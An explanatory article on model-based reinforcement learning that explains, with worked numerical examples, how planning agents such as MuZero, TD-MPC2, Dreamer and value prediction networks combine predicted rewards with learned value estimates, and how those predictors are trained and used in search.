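# Combining predicted rewards with bootstrapped value estimates in model-based planning agents

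## The sum that a planning agent computes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Some agents also plan by learning to predict the consequences of their actions and simulating different courses of action. Examples include MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games without access to the rules; TD-MPC2, which controls simulated robots; and Dreamer, a series of agents for video games and simulated control. The three differ in many details, but they evaluate a simulated future in much the same way. They add up the rewards predicted for the next few steps, then add a single learned estimate of the reward that will follow.

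### Reward, return and value

*Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter* (Bejjani, Papallas and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner for a robot that has to push one object across a crowded surface to a target region while leaving the other objects roughly where they are. The *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, which here means the position and orientation of the robot and of every object. An *action* is something the agent can do next. This robot can push in any of four directions or turn either way, for six actions in all. After every action the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. Here the reward is −1 per step until every object is in its goal region and 0 from then on, so the agent gets the highest total reward by finishing in the fewest steps.

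A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards the agent collects by following a policy, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its original value. Discounting also keeps the total finite in a task that never ends.

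The *value* of a state, written V^π(s), is the return that the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows policy π. Suppose the robot is three pushes from the goal and its policy takes it straight there. With γ = 0.9, the value of its state is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. The same state would have a lower value under a less direct policy, so a value depends on the policy as well as the state. An *action value*, written Q^π(s, a), is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards.

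Values at neighbouring states have to fit together. If the agent receives reward r and lands in state s′, then

V^π(s) = E[ r + γ V^π(s′) ],

where E stands for the average over whatever is random in the policy and the environment. This is the *Bellman equation*. The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that comes after it.

Reward and value are different quantities, but people often confuse them. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts this confusion first in a list of practical pitfalls. A commenter under *My AGI Threat Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with a slide. If the reward is for being high up, a state near the top of the slide has a high reward and a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. Suppose each state's reward equals its height, and an agent on the slide receives 3, then 1, then 0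 forever. At γ = 0.9, the top of the slide has a value of 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9. A bench at height 1, where the agent can stay forever, has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, though its immediate reward is only a third of the reward at the top of the slide.

The commenter argued that the value function ought to differ from the reward function, and that a value function is correct when it solves the Bellman equation for the given rewards and world. The post had treated such a difference as a fault in the agent, but its author accepted the correction. Comparing a value estimate with the reward in the same state therefore can't show whether the estimate is correct.

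### The formula

A planning agent looks ahead using three functions that it fits to its experience. The *learned model* takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. The state may be a compressed internal one, a list of numbers inside a neural network that a person couldn't recognise as a picture of the world. The *reward predictor* predicts the reward of each imagined step. In their survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) count the reward function as technically part of the model and note that it is usually the easier part to learn, since it adds only one number to the output. Separate names are still useful because one predictor can be accurate where the other is wrong. The *value estimate*, V̂, predicts the value of a state.

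Starting from the present state s_0, the agent imagines H steps along some course of action and scores it:

score = Σ γ^k r̂_k (k = 0 to H−1) + γ^H V̂(s_H)

The hats mark predictions. The first term is the sum of the discounted predicted rewards, r̂_0 to r̂_(H−1), from the imagined steps. H is the *horizon*, the number of steps whose rewards the agent adds up one by one. The imagined path stops at state s_H (a *leaf* in a search tree), and V̂(s_H) is the estimate of all the reward after that. The factor γ^H discounts this estimate because that reward begins H steps from now.

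*Bootstrapping* means using a learned estimate in place of rewards that the agent has neither seen nor simulated, and the whole sum is a *bootstrapped return*. The estimate does not have to be learned. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Deep Blue, the first chess computer to beat a human world champion, which stopped its searches early and evaluated the positions it had reached with a heuristic. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, later performed better using a neural network for this evaluation.

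The planner of Bejjani and colleagues computes almost exactly this sum, using the highest action value at the last state as V̂(s_H). It searches for the sequence of actions that maximises the sum, executes only the first action, observes where the objects actually went, and plans again. Its model is a physics simulator rather than a learned one. Its rewards are fixed in advance at −1 for every step until the goal, so all plans of the same length that fall short of the goal have the same total reward, and only the value term can rank them.

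### Why planners stop early

If the model could run to the end of the task, the agent could add up the rewards and do without a value estimate. One obstacle is the amount of computation this can take. With six actions, there are 36 sequences of two steps and about 60 million sequences of ten. Clever search avoids most of them, but planning all the way to the goal can still be slow. The planners that Bejjani and colleagues wanted to improve on worked this way and took from tens of seconds to minutes to produce a single plan, which is too slow for a robot that has to replan after every push.

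The other obstacle is that the model's errors can accumulate. To predict several steps ahead, the agent feeds the model's output back in as its next input, so a mistake at the first step carries into the second. As a rough illustration, a model that gets each step right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, gets ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. Real errors rarely follow such a simple pattern, since some cancel, others compound, and some affect only details that have no bearing on reward. Still, a prediction twenty steps ahead is generally less reliable than a prediction one step ahead.

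A planner that stops after H steps needs an estimate of the return from later steps. Without one, it treats that return as zero. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 might have to choose between two paths. The left path gives a reward of 1 on the first step and nothing afterward. The right path gives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 4, then ends. The true return is 1 on the left and 0.9³ × 4 = 2.916 on the right. A planner that looks two steps ahead and adds only rewards scores the left path 1 and the right path 0, so it goes left. A planner that looks three steps ahead makes the same choice because the reward of 4 arrives on the fourth step.

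An exact value estimate repairs this at any horizon. Two steps along the right path the agent stands in the path's third state, from which it will collect 0 and then 4, so the value there is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Discounted by two steps, that gives 0.81 × 3.6 = 2.916. The right path at each horizon looks like this:

| H | Rewards alone | Exact value of the last state | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.24 | 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.916 |
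| 2 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.81 × 3.6 = 2.916 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.729 × 4 = 2.916 |
| 4 | 2.916 | 0 | 2.916 + 0 = 2.916 |

The left path scores 1 in every row, and the agent goes right whichever row it uses.

### With exact predictions, the horizon makes no difference

The constant last column follows from the Bellman equation. Suppose the model and the rewards are exact, the imagined actions come from a policy π, and the value at the end is the exact value of that same π. Write S_H for the expected score with horizon H:

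S_H = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V^π(s_H) ]

By the Bellman equation, V^π(s_H) is the expected value of r_H + γ V^π(s_(H+1)). Substituting this into the last term gives

S_H = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + … + γ^H r_H + γ^(H+1) V^π(s_(H+1)) ] = S_(H+1).

Each extra step of lookahead moves one reward from the value term into the sum without changing the total, so S_0 = S_1 = S_2 = ... = V^π(s_0). If the agent chooses a few actions itself before reverting to π, the same substitution applies after those actions. This happens at the fork, where the agent chooses the first turn and then follows the path.

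When the horizon changes a score, one of the assumptions has failed. Either some prediction is wrong, or the policy that the agent is imagining differs from the policy that the value describes. The second can happen even when all the predictions and values are exact. For example, suppose the third state of the right path has an exit worth nothing, and V^π is the exact value of a policy that always takes it. With H = 2, the right path now scores 0. With H = 4, the planner can imagine walking past the exit, and the score is 2.916 again.

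Bejjani and colleagues ran into this mismatch. They first trained their value estimate on plans from an older planner, so it described the return of that planner's trajectories, not the ones the robot would follow under the new controller. They therefore adjusted the estimate by reinforcement learning.

The proof can also serve as a test. In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021) compute the score of one state at several horizons and use the spread of the results to measure the agent's ignorance. A wide spread means that the model, the value estimate or both are inaccurate in that region. A narrow spread is weaker evidence that both are accurate. As *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021) notes, for any model and policy, however bad the model, there is a value function that satisfies the Bellman equation inside that model.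 An agent using that model and value function would compute the same score at every horizon, but the score could be far from the return it would really get.

### From no lookahead to unlimited lookahead

At H = 0 the sum of rewards is empty and the score is V̂(s_0). Every course of action starts from the present state and so gets the same score, which means an agent with no lookahead needs action values to choose. It takes the action with the highest estimated value, without using the model. The agent behaves optimally if the estimates are those of an optimal policy, but no planning corrects them if they are poor. Bejjani and colleagues report that their agent succeeded much less often when it acted directly on the network's output than when it used the same network after a few steps of lookahead.

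At H = 1, the agent simulates each action for one step in the model and compares the resulting values of r̂_0 + γ V̂(s_1), the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with predictions substituted for the true quantities. This single step lets the agent compare actions using state values, without action-value estimates. All rewards after the first are still estimated by V̂.

As H grows without bound, γ^H shrinks towards zero (for γ below 1), and so does the value term. At γ = 0.9 and H = 50, the factor is about 0.005. In a task that ends, the value term disappears as soon as the imagined path reaches the end, because no reward remains. In both cases, the score depends entirely on the learned model and the reward predictor. Filos and colleagues describe the horizon as interpolating between a model-free estimate at zero and a purely model-based one at infinity. Planners used in practice have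 horizons between these extremes, usually much nearer to zero.

### Planning at decision time and training in imagination

Agents also differ in when they compute the sum. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) defines *decision-time planning* as a computation whose output is one action for the current state. The agent unrolls the model from that state, scores the alternatives, acts, and usually discards the scores. MuZero does this with a search tree. TD-MPC2 samples many action sequences, scores them, executes the first action of the best plan it finds, and plans again at the next step.

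*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes *background planning* as interacting with a world model during training to improve a policy or value function. Dreamer plans this way. While it trains, it imagines trajectories, computes bootstrapped returns along them, and adjusts its policy network towards actions that raise those returns. When Dreamer acts in the real environment, the policy network picks each action directly, without lookahead.

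The division is not strict, since MuZero also trains its networks on the results of its own searches. Alver and Precup classify any agent that plans while acting as a decision-time planner. In their comparison, background planning did better when both approaches took their classical form, which stores values and models in tables. Decision-time planning did as well or better in the modern forms, and one reason they give is that it learns its value estimates only from real experience. The experiments were small and meant as illustrations, so the ranking is tentative.

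The timing also affects how long a prediction error influences behavior. In a decision-time planner, an error in r̂ or in the model distorts one choice, and the agent then recomputes the sum from the next real state. In an agent like Dreamer, the same error shapes the policy during training, and its effect persists until further training removes it.

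## How the reward predictor and the value estimate are trained

An agent trains both predictors by adjusting its networks to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures the gap between their outputs and their *targets*. The reward predictor's target is the reward the agent received after taking an action in some state. The value estimate has no single observation to use as a target, because the agent can compute the full return only once the task ends, if it ever does. Most agents therefore build the value target from a few observed rewards plus another value estimate.

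On the right path of the fork in the previous section, the rewards were 0, 0, 0 and 4, with γ = 0.9. The target for the fourth reward is 4 throughout training. A value target for the first state that uses two observed rewards is 0 + 0 + 0.81 × V̂(third state). If the agent currently estimates the third state's value as 3 instead of the correct 3.6, the target is 2.43 instead of 2.916, and it stays wrong until that estimate is corrected.

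Old experience is also more useful for training the reward predictor than the value estimate. The reward for an action in a given state is the same whichever policy chose the action, so the reward predictor can learn from data of any age. Old data is riskier for the value estimate, because the rewards that a poor early policy collected are weak evidence of what the current policy would collect from the same state.

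### MuZero's joint loss

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, train MuZero's predictors together. MuZero stores the games it plays, including the observations, actions, rewards and search results. To train, it picks a moment t in a stored game and encodes the observations up to that point as an internal state. It then applies the learned model K times, feeding in the actions that it actually took in the game. K is 5 in all their experiments. At every step the network outputs a reward r, a value v and a policy p, and the loss compares them with what the stored game holds for that step:

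loss = Σ [ l^r(u_(t+k), r^k) + l^v(z_(t+k), v^k) + l^p(π_(t+k), p^k) ] + c‖θ‖²  (k = 0 to K)

Here u is the observed reward, z is the value target, and π is the improved policy that MuZero's search produced at that moment. The last term penalises large network weights. The internal state has no other training signal, so the reward and value errors train the learned model as well as the two predictors.

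For Atari games the value target is

z_t = u_(t+1) + γ u_(t+2) + … + γ^(n−1) u_(t+n) + γ^n ν_(t+n)

with n = 10. The *search value* ν is the average score that the tree search computed for the state it had reached by then. With MuZero's γ of 0.997, the factor γ^10 is about 0.97. In a game that paid 1 point per step forever, the true value would be about 333, and the ten observed rewards would supply just under 10 of it. The rest of the target would be an estimate.

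K is the number of steps the model takes during training, and n is the number of real rewards in a value target. Both are easy to confuse with the horizon H, but all three can differ in the same agent.

In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero trains its value estimate on the undiscounted final outcome (−1, 0 or +1), without bootstrapping. Schrittwieser and colleagues also drop the reward loss, because these games give no reward before the end. A MuZero search in Go therefore relies almost entirely on the value estimate, while in Atari it also uses predicted rewards.

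### Which rewards enter the value target

Like MuZero, Dreamer trains its reward predictor on stored experience, but it trains its value estimate on imagined rewards. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original version, in which the agent starts from states in its stored experience and imagines forward with its current policy. It combines the predicted rewards with its own value estimates into a λ-return, a weighted average of bootstrapped returns with different horizons, and trains the *critic*, the network that produces the value estimate, to match it. The world model stays fixed during this step.

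TD-MPC2 uses stored rewards for both predictors. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, give the value target as

q_t = r_t + γ Q̄(z′_t, p(z′_t))

where r_t is the reward in the stored data, z′_t is the next internal state, p is a policy network, and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the value network. Learning a value from one reward plus the next value in this way is *temporal-difference learning*. Since a network that trains on its own outputs can drift upwards, the agent keeps five value networks and uses the lower of two, picked at random, in each target. The target assumes that p chooses the next action, although the agent really acts by planning. Its value estimate thus describes a somewhat different policy from the one it follows.

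A wrong reward predictor therefore distorts the value estimate by different amounts in the three agents. If it is 0.01 too high at every step and γ = 0.997, a critic that learns only from imagined rewards, as Dreamer's does, settles at 0.01 / (1 − 0.997), or about 3.3, too high. In MuZero the error reaches the value target only through the search value. In a rough model where every search looks exactly five steps ahead, ten real rewards come before every five predicted ones, and the value settles about 1.1 too high, a third of Dreamer's error. In TD-MPC2 the value target contains no predicted rewards. The error can still affect the value indirectly, since both predictors read the same internal state, and it enters the score directly whenever the agent plans.

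In *λ-models*, Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) compared a MuZero-style agent, whose value targets begin with a real reward, with an agent that learned values from predicted rewards. The two performed similarly with networks of normal size, but the MuZero-style agent did better with much smaller networks. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that real rewards protected it from a poor reward predictor. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they didn't measure the reward errors.

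Later versions of Dreamer differ in how much they rely on predicted rewards. DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), adds a second critic loss for environments where rewards are hard to predict. This loss takes the returns from imagination as value estimates at stored states, then computes new targets using the real rewards between those states. It has a weight of 0.3, against 1 for the loss on imagined trajectories, so it reduces the effect of the reward predictor's errors without eliminating it. Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), improves its policy entirely inside the learned model, with a reward predictor labelling the imagined steps. This requires no interaction with the real environment, but it also means the agent collects no new experience that could expose a mistaken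 reward.

Real rewards also have a drawback, because they come from older policies. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* with EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns an Atari game from about two hours of play and so has to reuse old games many times. Their fix is to take fewer real rewards from older games and to run a fresh search, with the current networks, at the point where the real rewards stop. In the game Up'n Down, they compared value targets with returns measured by playing on. The fix cut the average error from 0.657 to 0.569 for games from an early stage of training, and from 0.441 to 0.397 for games from the last stage. It also makes the targets depend more on predicted rewards, but in this game the benefit evidently outweighed that drawback. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) mixes different kinds of value target and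 reports better results in most tasks than with multi-step targets alone.

### Keeping rewards and values on a common scale

A reward of 1 per step gives a value of about 333 at γ = 0.997. If one network learned both with a squared error, the value errors would dominate the loss. Scores also vary widely between games, and Hansen and colleagues wanted to use the same training settings for 104 tasks.

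The usual remedy is to compress the targets. In Atari, MuZero applies

h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1 + 0.001x)

to rewards and values alike, which turns 1 into about 0.42 and 333 into about 17.6. DreamerV3 uses a logarithm that also works for negative numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

This turns 1 into 0.69 and 333 into 5.8. TD-MPC2 also works on a logarithmic scale.

All three agents then treat the prediction as a classification problem. MuZero has 601 bins, one for each whole number from −300 to 300 on the compressed scale, and its network outputs a probability for each bin. A compressed target of 3.7 becomes a weight of 0.3 on bin 3 and 0.7 on bin 4. The loss is computed from probabilities, so it no longer grows with the size of the reward or value. Schrittwieser and colleagues found this more stable than a squared error in Atari. They kept the squared error for board games, where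 outcomes lie between −1 and 1.

Compression can distort averages, though, and a planner that adds up rewards needs averages. If a state gives a reward of 0 or 100 with equal probability, the planner should count it as 50. MuZero's network averages on the compressed scale, where 100 is about 9.15, and converting that average back gives only about 30. DreamerV3 spaces its bins exponentially on the original scale and averages there, which gives 50. Hafner and colleagues recommend this design specifically for random targets such as rewards and returns. They also initialise the output weights of the reward predictor and critic to zero, because randomly initialised networks sometimes predicted large rewards and delayed learning.

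### Predicting when an episode ends

The planning sum should stop when the game ends. If the agent can't detect the end, it will keep adding rewards that it will never receive.

DreamerV3 has a separate predictor that outputs the probability c that the episode continues, and the agent multiplies γ by c at each imagined step. The original Dreamer had a similar predictor for tasks that can end early. Small errors in c can cause large errors in the estimated value of a state. Suppose every step gives a reward of 1, the game is about to end, and the critic wrongly gives the next imagined state its usual value of 333. If c = 0.1, the predictor gives a 90% probability that the game is ending, but the agent still estimates the present state's value at about 34 instead of 1.

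MuZero does not predict whether a game has ended, and its search can continue past the end. During training, it treats a finished game as a state that leads only back to itself, so the network learns to predict a constant value from there on. Hansen and colleagues designed TD-MPC2 for tasks that never end, and its value target has no term for the end of an episode.

### Predicting a sum of rewards instead of each one

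In the Atari game Pong, a player who stands still while the ball flies past will clearly lose the point, but the exact frame in which the score changes is much harder to predict. The exact frame matters little for planning, since a one-step delay changes the discounted reward by only 0.3% at γ = 0.997.

Ye and colleagues therefore replaced EfficientZero's reward predictor with one that predicts the *value prefix*, the sum of discounted rewards along the imagined path so far. The predictor is an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Its target at each step is the running total of observed rewards. During search, the agent adds the discounted value estimate to this prediction.

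"Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data" tests EfficientZero on 26 Atari games, removing one of its three additions to MuZero at a time. A score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1 matches a human tester.

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without the fix for old value targets | 1.47 | 0.836 |
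| Without training the model to match real next states | 0.881 | 0.340 |

Removing the value prefix halved the median. The extra training of the learned model mattered even more.

The value prefix has an advantage because separate reward predictions are hard to learn from limited data, not because adding them causes errors. If the point might be lost at step 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability, a perfect reward predictor outputs −1/3 for each step, and the total is still about −1. Ye and colleagues trained both kinds of predictor on the same 100,000 steps of Pong. The step-by-step predictor had the lower error on its training data, but the value prefix had a much smaller error on new data five steps ahead, so the step-by-step predictor had overfitted. They also report that the value prefix seems to help early in training and much less later.

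### Bias when outcomes are random

MuZero's loss compares the value of an imagined state with a target from the real state k steps later. In a random environment, these may be different states even if the model is perfect. Suppose a coin flip leads to state A, worth 0, or state B, worth 10, and the model independently samples A or B with equal probability. In half the cases where the model samples A, the agent actually went to B, and the loss pulls the value of A towards 10. Averaged over many flips, this part of the loss is lowest when A and B are both valued at 5. MuZero's loss also has a term at k = 0 that trains values directly from real observations, which would limit this error.

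Voelcker and colleagues proved in 2023 that comparing values one or more steps ahead biases the value estimate, even with a perfect model. They then added random noise to the actions of a simulated running humanoid. Low noise had no effect, but at the highest noise level the MuZero-style agent's performance fell to that of a baseline without any value-based model loss. Performance fell less for a rival method that learns the model by comparing the values of imagined and real next states, but learns the values separately.

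*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) narrowed the claim by tracing the bias to randomness in the model, whether or not the environment is random. With one imagined step and no real rewards in the target, the average loss of a random model equals the squared error in its average value plus the variance of the values it imagines. In the coin example, the perfect model has no error in its average value, but the variance adds a penalty of 25. A model that always imagined a state worth 5 would have no penalty, so the loss favours models with too little randomness.

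MuZero and TD-MPC2 both use deterministic models, so by this analysis they avoid the bias. The agents in the 2023 humanoid test seem to have used deterministic models too, which makes that result harder to explain.

For stochastic models, the 2025 paper proposes a *calibrated* loss, meaning one that is minimized by the correct answer. The agent draws at least two imagined states, estimates the variance of their values, and subtracts it from the loss. This corrects the training of the model, but it does not fully correct a value estimate trained on the same loss, because it only makes the average over imagined states right and leaves the value of each state uncertain. The paper recommends training the model with the corrected loss and the value estimate with ordinary temporal-difference learning.

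On small, randomly generated problems, the corrected loss gave the lowest value errors except where the environment was close to deterministic. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even there, because the models started out highly random. In simulated control, the correction clearly improved the MuZero-style agent on humanoid tasks and made less difference on dog tasks. Every agent had the true reward function on the small problems, so those results can't show how the bias would interact with a faulty reward predictor.

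Voelcker and colleagues also prove that a deterministic model can be enough in a random environment. Under certain continuity conditions, for any random step, some single state has a value equal to the average value of the possible next states. In the coin example, that state would be worth 5. The proof covers only the value, and only for one step. A planner that looks further ahead also needs the right rewards from that state onwards, and a state with the right value can still have the wrong rewards over the next few steps.

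## Adding rewards and leaf values during search

Two agents with identical reward predictors and value estimates can still choose different actions, because the choice also depends on which futures they simulate and how they combine the predicted rewards and values. Value prediction networks, MuZero and TD-MPC2 all compute bootstrapped returns when choosing actions. A value prediction network searches a small tree to a fixed depth, MuZero grows an uneven tree one state at a time, and TD-MPC2 compares hundreds of short action sequences of equal length.

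### Value prediction networks

Planning agents with learned models have often predicted their next observation, such as a video game frame, and then estimated rewards and values from that prediction. In *Value Prediction Network*, Oh, Singh and Lee (2017) argued that planning needs only future rewards and values, so their network predicts these directly from an internal state without predicting the observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues later called this design perhaps the closest precursor to MuZero.

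The network has four modules. The encoding module turns an observation into an internal state, and the transition module predicts the next internal state after a given action. The outcome module predicts the reward for that action. The value module estimates the value of any internal state.

Researchers call an action that lasts several steps an *option*. In the main experiment, one option moves the agent along a corridor to the next junction. The outcome module predicts both the discounted sum of the rewards along the way and a discount for the option's duration. With γ = 0.9, a three-step option has a discount of 0.9³ = 0.729.

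For a planning depth of d, Oh and colleagues define the score of option o in state s recursively, with s′ as the next state:

Q^d(s, o) = r + γ V^d(s′)

V^d(s) = V(s) if d = 1

V^d(s) = (1/d) V(s) + ((d − 1)/d) max_o Q^(d−1)(s, o) if d > 1

At every state before the last, the planner takes a weighted average of two estimates of the state's value. One comes directly from the value module, and the other is the best score the planner finds by searching onwards. The search result gets more weight when more steps remain.

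Take the right path of the fork from the first section, where γ = 0.9 and the first three rewards are 0. Suppose d = 3 and the value module gives the next three states values of 2, 3 and 4. The correct values are 3.24, 3.6 and 4, so only the last estimate is accurate. The planner works backwards:

- The last state has a value of 4.
- For the state before it, the direct estimate is 3 and the search gives 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Each has a weight of 1/2, so the average is 3.3.
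- For the state before that, the direct estimate is 2 and the search gives 0.9 × 3.3 = 2.97. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, the average is about 2.65.
- The score of the first action is 0.9 × 2.65, or about 2.38.

The weights make every horizon from 1 to d count equally along the chosen path. The bootstrapped returns here are 1.8 for H = 1, 2.43 for H = 2 and 2.916 for H = 3, and their plain average is also 2.38. Averaging limits the effect of a bad estimate at any one depth, but here it makes the score less accurate because the return for H = 3 was exactly right.

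A full tree grows quickly with depth, so the planner expands only the b options with the highest one-step scores at each state. Oh and colleagues set b to 4 for the first three levels and to 1 after that. Their main task has four options, so the planner keeps all 64 three-step paths and extends each one along the option with the highest score. A bad value estimate can therefore stop the planner from searching a good path at all, in addition to distorting the sum.

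The main experiment uses a navigation game on a 10 × 10 grid with walls and eight goals. The agent has 20 steps, gains 2 points for each goal it reaches and loses 0.2 points per step. Collecting nearby goals is easy to learn, but finding the best route takes careful planning. In a random version, each goal moves with probability 0.3 per step, and an option sometimes repeats. The table gives average rewards. DQN is an agent that acts on estimated action values without a model.

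| Agent | Standard game | More walls than in training | Random version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to the nearest goal | 8.61 | 7.79 | 7.58 |
| DQN | 8.66 | 7.08 | 7.85 |
| Value prediction network, 1 step | 8.94 | 7.64 | 7.84 |
| Planner that predicts observations, 5 steps | 9.30 | 8.36 | 7.55 |
| Value prediction network, 5 steps | 9.29 | 8.31 | 8.11 |
| Exhaustive search that assumes no randomness | 9.71 | 8.98 | 7.64 |

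In the standard game, the one-step network closed about 30% of the gap between the nearest-goal rule and the best possible route, while the five-step network closed about 62%. Part of this improvement may come from better training, because the five-step network also used five-step planning to compute its value targets.

The planner that predicted observations worked just as well until the game became random. It then tended to predict an average of the possible pictures. If a goal could be in either of two squares, the average picture would show half a goal in each, and the value of that picture generally differs from the average value of the two real outcomes. Oh and colleagues suggest that their network avoided this problem because its internal states did not have to resemble an average picture.

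"Value Prediction Network" also reports results for a three-step version on nine Atari games, where it beat DQN in seven. The paper offers several possible reasons, including the lookahead itself, better internal states and more accurate value targets, but does not separate their effects. The network averaged 5,628 points in Seaquest, and two years later MuZero scored 999,977 with much more hardware.

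### How MuZero searches

MuZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible futures through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current state, follows actions down the tree, and adds one new state at the end. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

For every action a in a state s of the tree, MuZero stores a visit count N(s, a), a mean score Q(s, a), a predicted reward and the predicted next state. It also stores the *prior* P(s, a), the probability that the policy network gives the action. During the *selection* stage, each simulation takes the action with the highest value of

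Q̄(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q̄ is the mean score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and N(s) is the total number of visits to all actions from s. The factor c grows slowly with the number of visits but stays close to 1.25 in searches of this size. The first term favours actions that have scored well. The second is a bonus for actions with a high prior, and it shrinks as the simulations try the action more often.

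If 25 simulations have passed through a state, an action with a prior of 0.6 and 20 visits gets a bonus of 1.25 × 0.6 × 5 / 21, or about 0.18. An untried action with a prior of 0.1 gets 1.25 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.625. If the untried action starts with a score of 0, the next simulation selects it over the first action whenever the first action's rescaled score is below about 0.45.

An untried action with a prior of 0.01 has a bonus of only 0.06 at the same point, and 0.09 after 49 simulations. An Atari search may finish without trying that action. The agent would then never use the action's predicted reward or value estimate, even if both were accurate.

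The *expansion* stage begins when the simulation takes an action that the search has not tried from that state. The learned model predicts the reward and the next internal state, and the prediction network gives the new state a value and a policy. The tree already stores the rewards for the earlier part of the path, so each simulation needs only one new prediction from each network.

In the *backup* stage, the agent uses the new leaf to update every action on the path. If the path has l steps, the bootstrapped return from its k-th state is

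G^k = Σ γ^τ r^(k+1+τ) + γ^(l−k) v^l  (τ = 0 to l − 1 − k)

The superscripts on G, r and v are positions along the path, while those on γ are powers. The horizon is l − k, the number of steps between that state and the leaf. The agent adds the return to a running mean:

Q ← (N × Q + G) / (N + 1)

and then raises N by 1.

An action's mean value has to include the reward for taking it, so the update for the action leaving state k should use G^k, the return from that state. The update printed in the MuZero paper instead pairs each action with the return from the state it leads to, which would omit that reward. *MuZero Intuition* (Schrittwieser, 2020), a guide by the paper's first author, includes the reward by scoring an action as r(s, a) + γ v(s′). *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also includes it when restating MuZero's update.

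### Three simulations, worked through

Suppose γ = 0.9 and three simulations begin with the same action. The first stops at state A, the second continues from A to B, and the third continues from B to C. The predicted rewards for the steps into A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0, and the value estimates for these states are 5, 2 and 6.

| Simulation | Leaf | Return credited to the first action | Running mean |
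|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | B | 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 4.42 | 4.96 |
| 3 | C | 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 0 + 0.729 × 6 = 7.174 | 5.70 |

The same simulations also update the action from A to B. Its first return is 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, and its second is 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 6 = 6.86, so its mean is 5.33. The action from B to C has one return, 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

After three simulations, the first action's score is an average of returns with horizons of 1, 2 and 3. The early estimate for A stays in the average even though the search has since expanded beyond A. If the estimate for C is accurate, the action is worth 7.17 and its mean is about 1.5 too low. Another 47 simulations that each returned 7.17 would raise the mean to about 7.09.

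Averaging also limits the effect of a single inaccurate leaf value. In a value prediction network, the planner takes the maximum over the options at each state, so one value that is far too high can determine the score of the whole branch. In MuZero, the same error affects only one of the many returns being averaged. It still leads the search to run more simulations in that branch, but those simulations add deeper leaves whose estimates can correct the mean.

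When MuZero plays greedily, it takes the action with the most visits rather than the one with the highest mean value. During training, it samples actions according to their visit counts so that it keeps trying alternatives. Predicted rewards and values therefore affect the choice indirectly, by changing how often the search visits each action.

### Rescaling the scores

The selection formula adds a score to a bonus that is usually around 1 or less. This is a problem in Atari because, as Schrittwieser notes, the highest possible score is 21 in Pong and over a million in Atlantis. With raw scores in Atlantis, the prior would hardly matter. MuZero therefore rescales every mean with the lowest and highest means in the current tree:

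Q̄ = (Q − min) / (max − min)

If the means in a tree run from 300 to 340, an action with a mean of 330 gets a normalized value of 0.75. The agent does not need to know in advance how large a game's scores can be.

Because of this rescaling, doubling every predicted reward and every value estimate would leave the search unchanged, but doubling only the rewards would give them more weight relative to the value estimates and could change the choice. The formula also stretches small differences. If every mean in the tree lies between 333.0 and 333.1, that 0.1 gap is stretched to the full range from 0 to 1, and a small prediction error can outweigh the prior.

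In chess, shogi and Go, every intermediate reward is zero and the discount γ is 1, so the return G^k equals the leaf's value estimate v^l, taken from the point of view of the player to move. An action's score is the average value estimate of the leaves below it, so searching deeper only changes which positions the value network evaluates.

### A mixture of horizons

The path length H varies within a MuZero search, and the mix of lengths depends on the policy network and the number of simulations. If the policy network puts nearly all its probability on one action in each state, most simulations follow the same line of play and the tree becomes deep and narrow. When the probability is spread more widely, the simulations cover more alternatives and the paths tend to be shorter. Each simulation adds one state, so a search with 50 simulations can't go deeper than 50 steps.

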